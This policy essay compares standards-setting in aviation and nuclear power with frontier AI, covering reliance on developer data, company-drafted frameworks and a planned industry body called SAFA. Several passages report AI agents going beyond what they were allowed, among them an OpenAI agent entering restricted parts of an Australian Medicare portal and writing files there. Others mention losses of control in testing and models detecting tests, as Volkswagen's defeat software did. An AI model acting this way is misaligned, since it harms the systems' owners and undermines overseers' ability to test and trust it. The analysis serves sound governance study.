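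The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group, objected at once. It said in 2016 that the standard would require a cut of only 4% over 12 years, when market forces alone would probably deliver more than 10%. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, later checked this claim for the ICCT. They bought records of aircraft deliveries and estimated fuel use with Piano, a commercial program that models aircraft performance. The average aircraft delivered in 2024 was 8% better than the 2028 limit. The margin had already reached 6% by 2016 or 2019 (the paper gives both dates). About 5% of passenger aircraft delivered in 2024 still did not meet the limit.

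The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion when it wrote the standard into American law. Much of the data behind CAEP's analysis was commercially sensitive, so the agency repeated the work using only public sources. EPA (2021) projected that the standard would not reduce emissions, because every affected aircraft would either meet the limit or go out of production first.

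CAEP's own modelling had shown savings of up to about 350 million tonnes of CO2 by 2040, according to the agency's technical document, EPA (2020). The gap came mainly from CAEP's assumption that aircraft technology would not improve after 2016 or 2017. CAEP also assumed that Airbus would build the A380 until 2040, but in 2019 Airbus announced that production would end by 2021. However, CAEP had made these assumptions to compare possible limits, and ICAO warned against using the results for any other purpose.

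Defenders of the standard say it was never meant to force progress. Owen writes that the limit for aircraft in production was meant to prevent backsliding and end production of the worst performers, and that the limit for new designs should drive improvement. The EPA added that American manufacturers benefit from the same rules everywhere. But manufacturers decide when to launch a new design. Hameed and Rutherford point out that Boeing plans no new designs until the mid-2030s apart from the 777X, and that by January 2025 nobody had certified an aircraft to the limit for new designs.

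Boeing replied that the standard had already affected its designs. In Flightglobal's *Airline industry set to show it is serious about CO2*, Julie Felgar of Boeing called the standard stricter than the company had expected a few years earlier, and said Boeing had kept it in mind when designing the 737 MAX and 777X. If so, some of the improvement the ICCT credits to the market may be due to the standard. But airlines also want lower fuel bills, so nobody can say how much.

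In March 2026 ICAO tightened both limits. According to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*, the limit for new designs will become 10% stricter in 2031. From 2035, aircraft of 70 to 115 tonnes already in production, such as most 737 MAXs, will have to meet the 2016 limit for new designs, which is about 4% stricter than the 2028 rule. For in-production aircraft above 150 tonnes, the 2035 rule is about 6% stricter. The average aircraft delivered in 2024, with its 8% margin, would probably pass already. Hameed and Rutherford had asked for 15%.

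The EPA says ICAO deliberately made the first limit a "technology following" standard, based on aircraft already in production or development. Confidential data don't explain why the limit was so loose. The ICCT and the EPA both showed how little it required without using CAEP's confidential data, so committee members could have found this out too.

Outsiders had more difficulty finding out what manufacturers could build next and at what cost. The EPA hired a consultancy, ICF, to estimate this independently, but ICF still relied partly on industry interviews. For example, it asked manufacturers what they knew about drag-reducing grooved coatings. CAEP therefore depended little on company data for aircraft already on sale, but much more for future ones. Owen reports that the working groups have since looked at using public data for future limits.

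### What nuclear operators report to governments

The IAEA gets its information on nuclear plants mainly through governments. Officially nominated contacts in each country supply the figures it publishes on each reactor's output and shutdowns. For safety problems, it runs the International Reporting System for Operating Experience with the OECD's nuclear agency. Each participating country has a coordinator, usually at the regulator, who decides which events to report and explains their causes and lessons. Reporting is voluntary, and participating countries together typically file fewer than a hundred reports a year. Only participants can read the full reports, but the agencies publish summaries.

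For severe accidents, however, a convention that states adopted months after Chernobyl requires a government to give prompt notice, directly or through the IAEA, to other countries that a radioactive release could affect.

WANO, the operators' own association, collects much of the plant data that the IAEA does not. Its members share reports of minor faults and near misses as well as serious events, and they compare their plants on a common set of indicators. WANO publishes industry-wide results but keeps each plant's figures confidential. The IAEA sees only the data that WANO chooses to pass on, and the same is true of WANO's peer reviews.

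National regulators limit this dependence because they can demand data. American operators, for example, must report serious faults to the regulator within 60 days, and the regulator publishes the reports. If the IAEA needed more detail, it could ask a member government that already had it.

### What only AI developers can supply

Few governments could do the same for AI. A developer may be the only source of test results for an unreleased model, and it also decides what they mean. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold partly from test scores and partly by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A standards body that received only the conclusion could not tell how close the decision had been.

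Developers have also become more secretive about training. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may be because the test was harder. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training and what happened once people were using their models.

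Records of how a company uses a model internally are even harder to get. OpenAI's framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Yet agents that a developer runs internally may have more freedom than any customer's agents, and nobody outside the company sees what they do unless something goes wrong on another organisation's computers.

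Developers also hold most of the evidence about incidents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing. These totals may count different things, but only OpenAI can explain how they relate. Only OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents ran, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of misbehavior per task as aviation regulators calculate accidents per flight.

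A standards body also cannot use these lists of published incidents to rank companies. A developer with two published incidents may have safer agents than OpenAI, or it may just publish less. If the body treated a long list as proof of danger, it would reward companies for not disclosing incidents.

### The Medicare portal

Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about a breach of a government website. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the country's public healthcare costs got into restricted parts of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, a government agency, 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The public found out on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's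 breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

OpenAI and the Australian government agree on part of what happened. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Neither side had evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

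The Australian portal's own records probably showed the visit from the first day, but nobody recognised it. Investigators could use such records to check whether the model wrote any files, but they would need OpenAI's records to learn why it went beyond the public pages or whether it had done the same in other countries.

The government was also slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra, and two weeks passed between OpenAI's notification and the public announcement. A faster report from the company would have helped only if officials had known how to respond to it.

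Existing reporting laws might not have made OpenAI act sooner. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the term mostly covers deaths, injuries and events that point to a much higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A visit to a statistics portal falls far short of that. Even if the visit had qualified under California's law, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not Australia.

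### How one missing result changes a limit

A single missing result can change a standard even if everyone does the arithmetic correctly. In a hypothetical example, an AI standards body wants to limit the risk of hacking. It gives each model a quick written test, then lets the model attack 100 practice networks. The network test is expensive, so the body wants to use the written score instead. It decides to allow the sale of a model without extra safeguards if the model would break into no more than 10 networks.

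| Model (invented) | Written test score | Networks broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Released model A | 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Released model B | 50 | 4 of 100 |
| Released model C | 60 | 6 of 100 |
| Unreleased model D | 70 | 16 of 100 |

The body sees only the three released models. Among these, each extra 10 points on the written test goes with two more break-ins, so the body extrapolates and expects 10 break-ins at a score of 80. It sets the limit at 80.

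Model D's developer knows the line is wrong, because it predicts 8 break-ins at a score of 70 and D made 16. If the true rate were 8%, a result this high would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. Once the body includes D, it can draw a new line between C and D, which reaches 10 break-ins at a score of 64, so the limit falls from 80 to 64.

The developer could sell D without extra safeguards under the old limit but not under the new one. The body's statisticians, however skilled, were missing one row of the table, and the developer never had to lie or even send anyone to a meeting.

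### Why the dependence is stronger in AI

Developers control this channel more than any other, because they decide what data to share unless the law requires them to disclose it. A standards body can refuse to admit an observer, but refusing a company's data would only leave the body less informed.

An AI standards body can find substitutes for company data about released models, as the ICCT did for aircraft, because anyone with enough money can test a model that is on sale. Unreleased models have no equivalent of Piano, the aircraft performance software. Outsiders can use aerodynamics to estimate a planned aircraft's fuel use fairly well from its size, weight and engines, but nobody can use a new AI model's size and computing power to predict reliably how it will behave.

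Confidentiality makes the data hard to check in all three fields. CAEP at least knows which aircraft types exist and can ask for missing figures, whereas an AI committee may not know that model D exists. The ICCT could challenge CAEP's limit because it had its own figures, but a campaign group that suspected an AI developer of hiding a bad result would have no data to cite.

As with audits, the developers' near-monopoly on expertise only partly explains the dependence on company data, because companies control their own records however much outsiders know. Expertise would matter more once a government had the records and needed to interpret them. A disclosure law alone would therefore achieve less in AI than in nuclear power, where regulators have specialists to read what they receive.

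### Reporting duties, public tests and whistleblowers

Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence most, provided the company didn't decide which incidents to report. OpenAI's framework says that the company analyses each incident to determine whether the law requires a report. A better rule would list events that developers must always report, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission, however little damage it did. Developers would also have to report the number of tasks their agents had run and all test results above a certain level, including those for unreleased models. Under that rule, the body would have had the row for model D, but it would still have depended on the developer to run the test properly and report the result honestly.

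Public test facilities would solve part of that problem, because governments could run the tests themselves. But testing wouldn't let them reconstruct a training run or what agents did inside the company last month. A product may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' exhaust on the road, and two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. AI models sometimes detect tests too, so a public laboratory would still need the developer's records of ordinary use for comparison.

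Whistleblowers can reveal that a company is hiding something, which neither a reporting form nor a laboratory is likely to do. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and in November 2025 the EU opened a confidential channel for reports about AI. But whistleblowers rarely come forward and know only some of the facts, so a body can't base a limit on their reports. They are useful mainly as a deterrent, since a developer is less likely to leave model D out of a report if twenty employees know its score and can safely say so.

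Aviation also collects reports of less serious problems through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976 for American pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses from developers' staff, who might trust a research agency more than a regulator. It would work only if contracts and confidentiality policies allowed staff to use it.

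An international body would also have to decide who receives the reports. It could borrow the nuclear rule on early notification, under which governments warn the countries that an accident might affect. If the United States had joined such an arrangement and required OpenAI to report break-ins within three days, Australia could have known about the Medicare breach in June. As with nuclear accidents, the arrangement would depend on the home government passing on the warning, even when the news was bad for one of its leading companies.

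## Rules first drafted by companies

A rule on reporting AI incidents needs a list of reportable events and a severity scale, and a company may write both before any standards body exists. By September 2026, OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called the framework a company-led effort that OpenAI hoped would inform federal reporting rules.

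Companies also gain influence when industry writes a text first and a public body then copies it into a rule, refers to it, or treats a company that follows it as complying with the law. Drafting first is an advantage because anyone who wants something different has to propose and justify a change.

### How an industry text on aircraft software became the norm

Aviation regulators rely on industry documents for much of their technical detail. The main publishers are RTCA (a non-profit in Washington), its European counterpart EUROCAE, and the engineering society SAE International. Company engineers do much of the drafting, and regulators' staff take part.

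One of these documents, DO-178C, covers the software in airliners. In 2005 RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to revise the 1992 edition. The committee worked by consensus, and RTCA approved the new text in December 2011. In July 2013 the FAA issued a circular accepting DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets its regulations. EASA accepted it too.

DO-178C sorts aircraft software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, the software is at level A and its developer must meet 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26. A supplier could propose a different method, but it would have to convince the regulator that its method was as good. Nearly everyone uses DO-178C instead, which makes it close to compulsory.

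The document is mainly used to check that software does what its designers specified. In the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's MCAS software largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification itself was dangerous. Other assessments were supposed to catch that flaw. The manufacturer also does most of the work on those assessments, often using methods from SAE documents.

ICAO's rules also draw on industry texts. Its annex on aircraft operations refers to a EUROCAE document, ED-112, for how flight recorders should be built to survive a crash. States adopted the annex, but an industry committee had worked out those details.

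### Boiler codes and small reactors

The best-known privately written standard in nuclear power is the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which dates from 1914, when boilers often exploded. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made parts of it binding since 1971. The IAEA's requirements for reactor design leave such codes in place and direct designers to follow the relevant national and international ones.

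The Commission's staff sit on ASME's committees, review each new edition and add conditions where they disagree. Under the American accreditation rules that ASME follows, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

Companies can misuse a private code without changing its text. In 1971 John James was a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. He was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman helped word a question that McDonnell & Miller sent to ASME, and the chairman then drafted the reply. The reply implied that a rival's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust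 law.

For small modular reactors, the IAEA now involves industry earlier. Its Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative has one track for regulators and another for industry. The industry group on codes and standards includes 44 organisations from 18 member states, according to Fischer's *IAEA NHSI Industry Track Topical Group 2*. The World Nuclear Association is a key partner and leads the group's work on engineering standards for design and construction.

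In 2023 the group asked selected regulators about their practices. A year later it issued a working paper on approving parts that take a long time to make, such as pressure vessels. A factory might soon make several identical vessels for customers in different countries, but one country has no way to approve inspections on behalf of another. The regulatory and industry tracks are now preparing a joint IAEA document on the problem, and Fischer expects it in early 2027. It will be a technical document rather than a safety standard, so no government will have to follow it, but a committee that later writes a standard on the subject will probably start by reading it.

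### How companies' safety frameworks passed into law

Frontier developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each, along with the safeguards the company will add when a model crosses it. The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to publish such frameworks.

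The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, has a similar structure. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety and security framework and a report on each model. The reports resemble the "system cards" developers were already publishing. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Neither text sets the thresholds itself. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that can guide an amateur through three of the ten steps in making a pathogen, and another sets its threshold at six. Each then releases a model that manages five steps. The first has broken its framework and could be fined in California, but the second has kept its promise, even though its model is equally dangerous. Lawmakers avoided choosing a number they might have got wrong, but they also gave developers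 a reason to set higher thresholds.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, goes further and argues that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own regime "almost intact". That can't be true of the whole Act, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published its framework. The claim fits the Code's safety chapter better, but the companies weren't the only source of that chapter or of California's law. METR helped devise the idea of such frameworks, independent chairs led the drafting of the Code, and California's legislators drew on a report by academics the governor had appointed.

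OpenAI has said openly that it wants these texts to spread further. Lehane describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt increasingly similar safeguards until these form a national baseline that Congress can make law. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company also wants the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but would not block their release. If Congress agreed, a structure that began in companies' own policies would become American law, and American delegates would have good reason to defend it abroad.

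Developers are also working on the technical detail. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards and existing frameworks into criteria that an assessor can check. The post also presents OpenAI's internal framework as a source of practices that others can test and improve. If an international body required developers only to monitor their models "adequately", auditors could use Appia's criteria to decide what counts as adequate.

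### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The leading developers already have an organisation for sharing safety practices, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports but doesn't enforce them, and three of its founders now want something stronger.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working together. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed in July that an American organisation should test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

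On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the organisation by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that SAFA would spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to supplement the tests it already runs.

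SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the plan for SAFA leaves this out.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of rules | The SEC must approve most rule changes, usually after public comment | No government approval |
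| Membership | The law requires it of nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to the courts | Not announced |

SAFA could adopt a rule at its next meeting giving developers 90 days to tell a victim that one of their agents had broken into its computers. Under that rule, OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach would have met the industry standard. FINRA, by contrast, would have to send a comparable rule to the SEC, and brokers' customers could object before it took effect.

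The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. According to 李, it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, and the White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

A government supervisor would bring its own problems. Gadinis points out that since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A FINRA for AI under such an agency might follow the president's wishes instead of the developers'. Gadinis prefers an independent board whose members have given up their ties to the industry.

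Reports about SAFA's leadership don't fully agree. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists Krishnan among several people under discussion, some of whom had not been formally contacted. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Beth Barnes, the head of METR. Barnes would bring independence from the developers, but if SAFA certified auditors, METR might need certification from an organisation that Barnes advised.

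SAFA appears not to have launched by early December, and its scope is unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine when a model has to be evaluated. The three founders could therefore influence which of their competitors came under the rules.

### OpenAI's proposals for international standards

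OpenAI also published a plan for governments, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026, two days before Sam Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. As Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the United States would lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models, building on the national AI institutes. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process and consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics.

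The standards would cover three subjects:

- how to measure the amount of AI research that a company's models do without human help
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity

OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. Like OpenAI's document, the international call that Finland published that week supported common standards and incident reports, but it also asked for mandatory testing before release.

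OpenAI does want binding rules at home. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and argued that democratically accountable standards should replace private governance by the laboratories. The company may simply think that national laws are more realistic than a treaty. But having national laws without a treaty would also suit it, because it could deal mainly with one legislature that it knows well.

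OpenAI supported its plan by citing aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. But a country that departs from an ICAO standard has to declare the difference, and its airlines may lose access to foreign airports. OpenAI's plan, as Constantin describes it, puts no such pressure on countries. It is closer to the way regulators use DO-178C, but without the regulations that make following DO-178C worthwhile.

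In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, Curi (2026) expected industry recommendations to heavily inform the American approach to coordinating with China on AI risk. American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of serious incidents, and OpenAI was offering a way to define them.

In a newer proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to a summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were good enough before going further. The proposal doesn't say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

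OpenAI did suggest part of the measure. It published how its models' perplexity had changed over time and proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers already track it during training. Measuring it takes little compute and the result is hard to dispute, but it depends on which text the model has to predict. A developer that chose the text would have some influence over when it had to stop.

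### Speed, working knowledge and the critics

Companies can write a standard quickly because they don't need the agreement of dozens of governments. Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18 to 36 months to write each standard. Engineers at AI developers could write a usable one in weeks, and their employers would be more likely to follow it than an ISO standard.

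The engineers also know which rules are practical. Suppose a committee wants a person to review every suspicious action by a developer's internal agents. If the agents take 10 million actions a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. An outside committee might not discover this until the rule was in force. A developer would see it at once and could propose a better rule, such as reviewing only actions that affect another organisation's systems. But nobody outside the developer would know whether the false alarm rate was really one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

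Roberts and Ziosi, researchers at Oxford, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards to find out which organisations should write which standards. They conclude that traditional standards organisations such as ISO should handle "trailing-edge" problems, on which experts broadly agree, through general rules about process and management, and that national AI institutes and business consortia should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test a new model. The traditional organisations have faster procedures, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture more likely.

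The study examined only one problem in detail, fairness in language models, and doesn't present it as representative of the whole field. Fairness depends heavily on national values and discrimination law, so agreeing on it may be harder than agreeing on how to test whether a model can hack a bank.

The proposed division of labour also groups institutes with consortia, although governments fund the institutes and developers fund the consortia. If an AI standards body left leading-edge work to the Frontier Model Forum, developers would draft the parts that matter most for the newest models. This might go badly because, as Roberts and Ziosi explain, companies gain directly from standards that let their products work together, such as those for the internet, but have weaker reasons to write strict standards against harm to other people unless someone pressures them.

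Some interviewees said companies like OpenAI were largely absent from traditional standards organisations because they had no history of taking part and little incentive to learn how. OpenAI now says it participates in ISO's main AI committee. It may be catching up, but it has put its most ambitious ideas into its own organisations and proposals.

Critics of SAFA object mostly to who would take part. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry.

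SAFA's standards would not necessarily be weak. Its founders might well want strict ones, especially if these also slowed their competitors. But a supervisor like the SEC would at least have to explain why it accepted a lenient rule.

### Could an AI body start from a different text?

The history of other standards suggests that an intergovernmental body would probably build on existing rules, even though it could formally start from scratch. The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to change the core of the 1992 edition as little as possible and put newer techniques into separate supplements. Manufacturers had trained their staff and built their tools around the old text, so there was a good safety argument for keeping it.

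Accounting is a more striking case because reformers changed the institution itself. Gadinis recounts that the profession's own bodies set up an international committee in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 an independent, full-time board took over. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis offers this as a model for AI. But one of the new board's first acts was to adopt the committee's existing standards, and some of them are still in force in revised form.

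An AI body would probably face the same choice. António Guterres has asked states to agree on a framework by November 2027. If SAFA launched early that year, it could certify auditors and collect incident reports for months before states agreed on a framework, and probably for years before a new body adopted its first standard. If SAFA graded incidents only by deaths and financial damage, the Medicare breach would get the lowest grade, even though a model had entered a system nobody wanted it to enter. A new body that wanted to grade incidents by loss of control would have to reclassify every earlier report, and many wouldn't contain the necessary details.

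Switching standards should still be easier for AI than it was for the internet. Roberts and Ziosi write that ISO tried to create its own internet standards and largely failed, because newer organisations had more support. Computers must follow the same internet standards to exchange data, but two AI developers can follow different safety standards and still sell their models. A country could therefore adopt a stricter incident scale without waiting for everyone else.

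Developers' expertise gives them more influence through drafting than companies have in older industries, mainly because few governments have the engineers to do what the US nuclear regulator does with ASME's code, which is to find a weak paragraph and write a better condition. But once a company publishes its draft, outside experts can study it at leisure, which they can't do with a result from an unreleased model. They still can't see which tests the company considered and dropped.

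Some other texts already exist to start from. The UK AI Security Institute has its own test methods, and the EU's Code has had independent chairs and public scrutiny. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, had drafted. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the negotiations took only two months. Broad principles are much easier to write than a test protocol, but developers were evidently willing to sign a text somebody else had drafted.

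States that want an AI standards body could pay two or three national institutes to start drafting rules now, before the body exists. The institutes could leave much of the detail on securing computers or monitoring agents to company engineers and concentrate on the parts where a developer's interests matter most, such as capability thresholds and the definition of a reportable incident. SAFA's draft would then be one of several, and SAFA's founders would have to explain why it was better.

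## Rivalry among developers and opposition from other groups

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority together, but they also compete for the same customers. If developers wanted different rules, an international body could hear each one's case against the others, and their influence would partly cancel out. Their influence would therefore depend on how far they agreed and whether other participants could oppose them.

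### Who signed what

The EU's Code of Practice is a useful test because signing it has legal consequences. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta signed none of it. According to Euronews (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act.

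A company may sign a code without liking its rules. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Meta doesn't refuse every European code. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that it accepted one on labelling AI-generated content in 2026.

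Since then, developers have had several other texts to sign, including an industry letter defending open-weight models and a safety commitment at the White House. No two of these five American developers have the same record:

| Developer | EU Code (2025) | Open-weights letter (July 2026) | White House commitment (September 2026) | Paris Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
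| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | SpaceX signed | Yes | No |

The last column is the hardest to interpret. Google may have objected to the Paris text, or its lawyers may have needed more time. LaCasse reports that Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles in December.

### Open weights and slowing down

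The letter on open-weight models shows a conflict between business models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against such models. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed the letter when it appeared on 24 July, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not. Within three days, Anthropic was the only major developer that had not signed.

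Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 signatories in its final version. It argues that open models keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier and let more people look for flaws, and it warns against "premature restrictions". In a reply on behalf of Anthropic, Dario Amodei said the company had never asked for a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a defence against it could take years.

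Amodei also mentioned the accusation that Anthropic was protecting its business, and denied it. Outsiders can't check his motives, but they can work out which companies a given rule would burden. If a standard required developers to cut off anyone who misused a powerful model, Anthropic could comply easily because its models stay on its own servers, while a company that had published its weights couldn't comply at all. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but added that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

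Developers also disagree about slowing down. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should make its own models safe, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that no new laws were necessary. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed deliberate pacing but warned that "a handful of entities" must not control it.

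The companies that want to slow down don't necessarily trust each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, so rivalry can lead companies to ask a standards body for the same rule, one that binds their competitors too.

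### What developers agree on

Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, so one light set of rules would suit them better than dozens of different ones. They also share an interest in deciding how their models are tested, and three of them hope to do so through their planned standards authority.

All five developers in the table signed the White House text, along with Nvidia. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the text calls for independent audits and strong internal controls but has no announced means of enforcement. Two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start" and Huang said developers were "moving together as one".

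Developers seem to split over rules that would help some of them at the expense of others, such as rules on open weights, and to agree more easily on texts that leave enforcement to the developers. The evidence is thin, with only a handful of texts from about 18 months. There is also an important exception to this pattern, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for mandatory national rules that Meta doesn't want.

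### Airlines, aircraft makers and reactor owners

In aviation, the deepest division is between buyers and sellers. ICAO's *GRSS2011 Partners and Supporters*, a list from a runway safety conference, includes separate associations for airlines, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. Airlines want cheap maintenance, while engine makers earn much of their profit from it. In 2016 IATA complained to the European Commission about competition in engine repairs, and withdrew the complaint two years later after the engine maker CFM agreed to make things easier for independent workshops. Airlines also learn a lot about an aircraft by flying and repairing it, so they can contradict its manufacturer in a committee. Most companies that use a frontier model only send it questions over the internet, so they learn much less about it.

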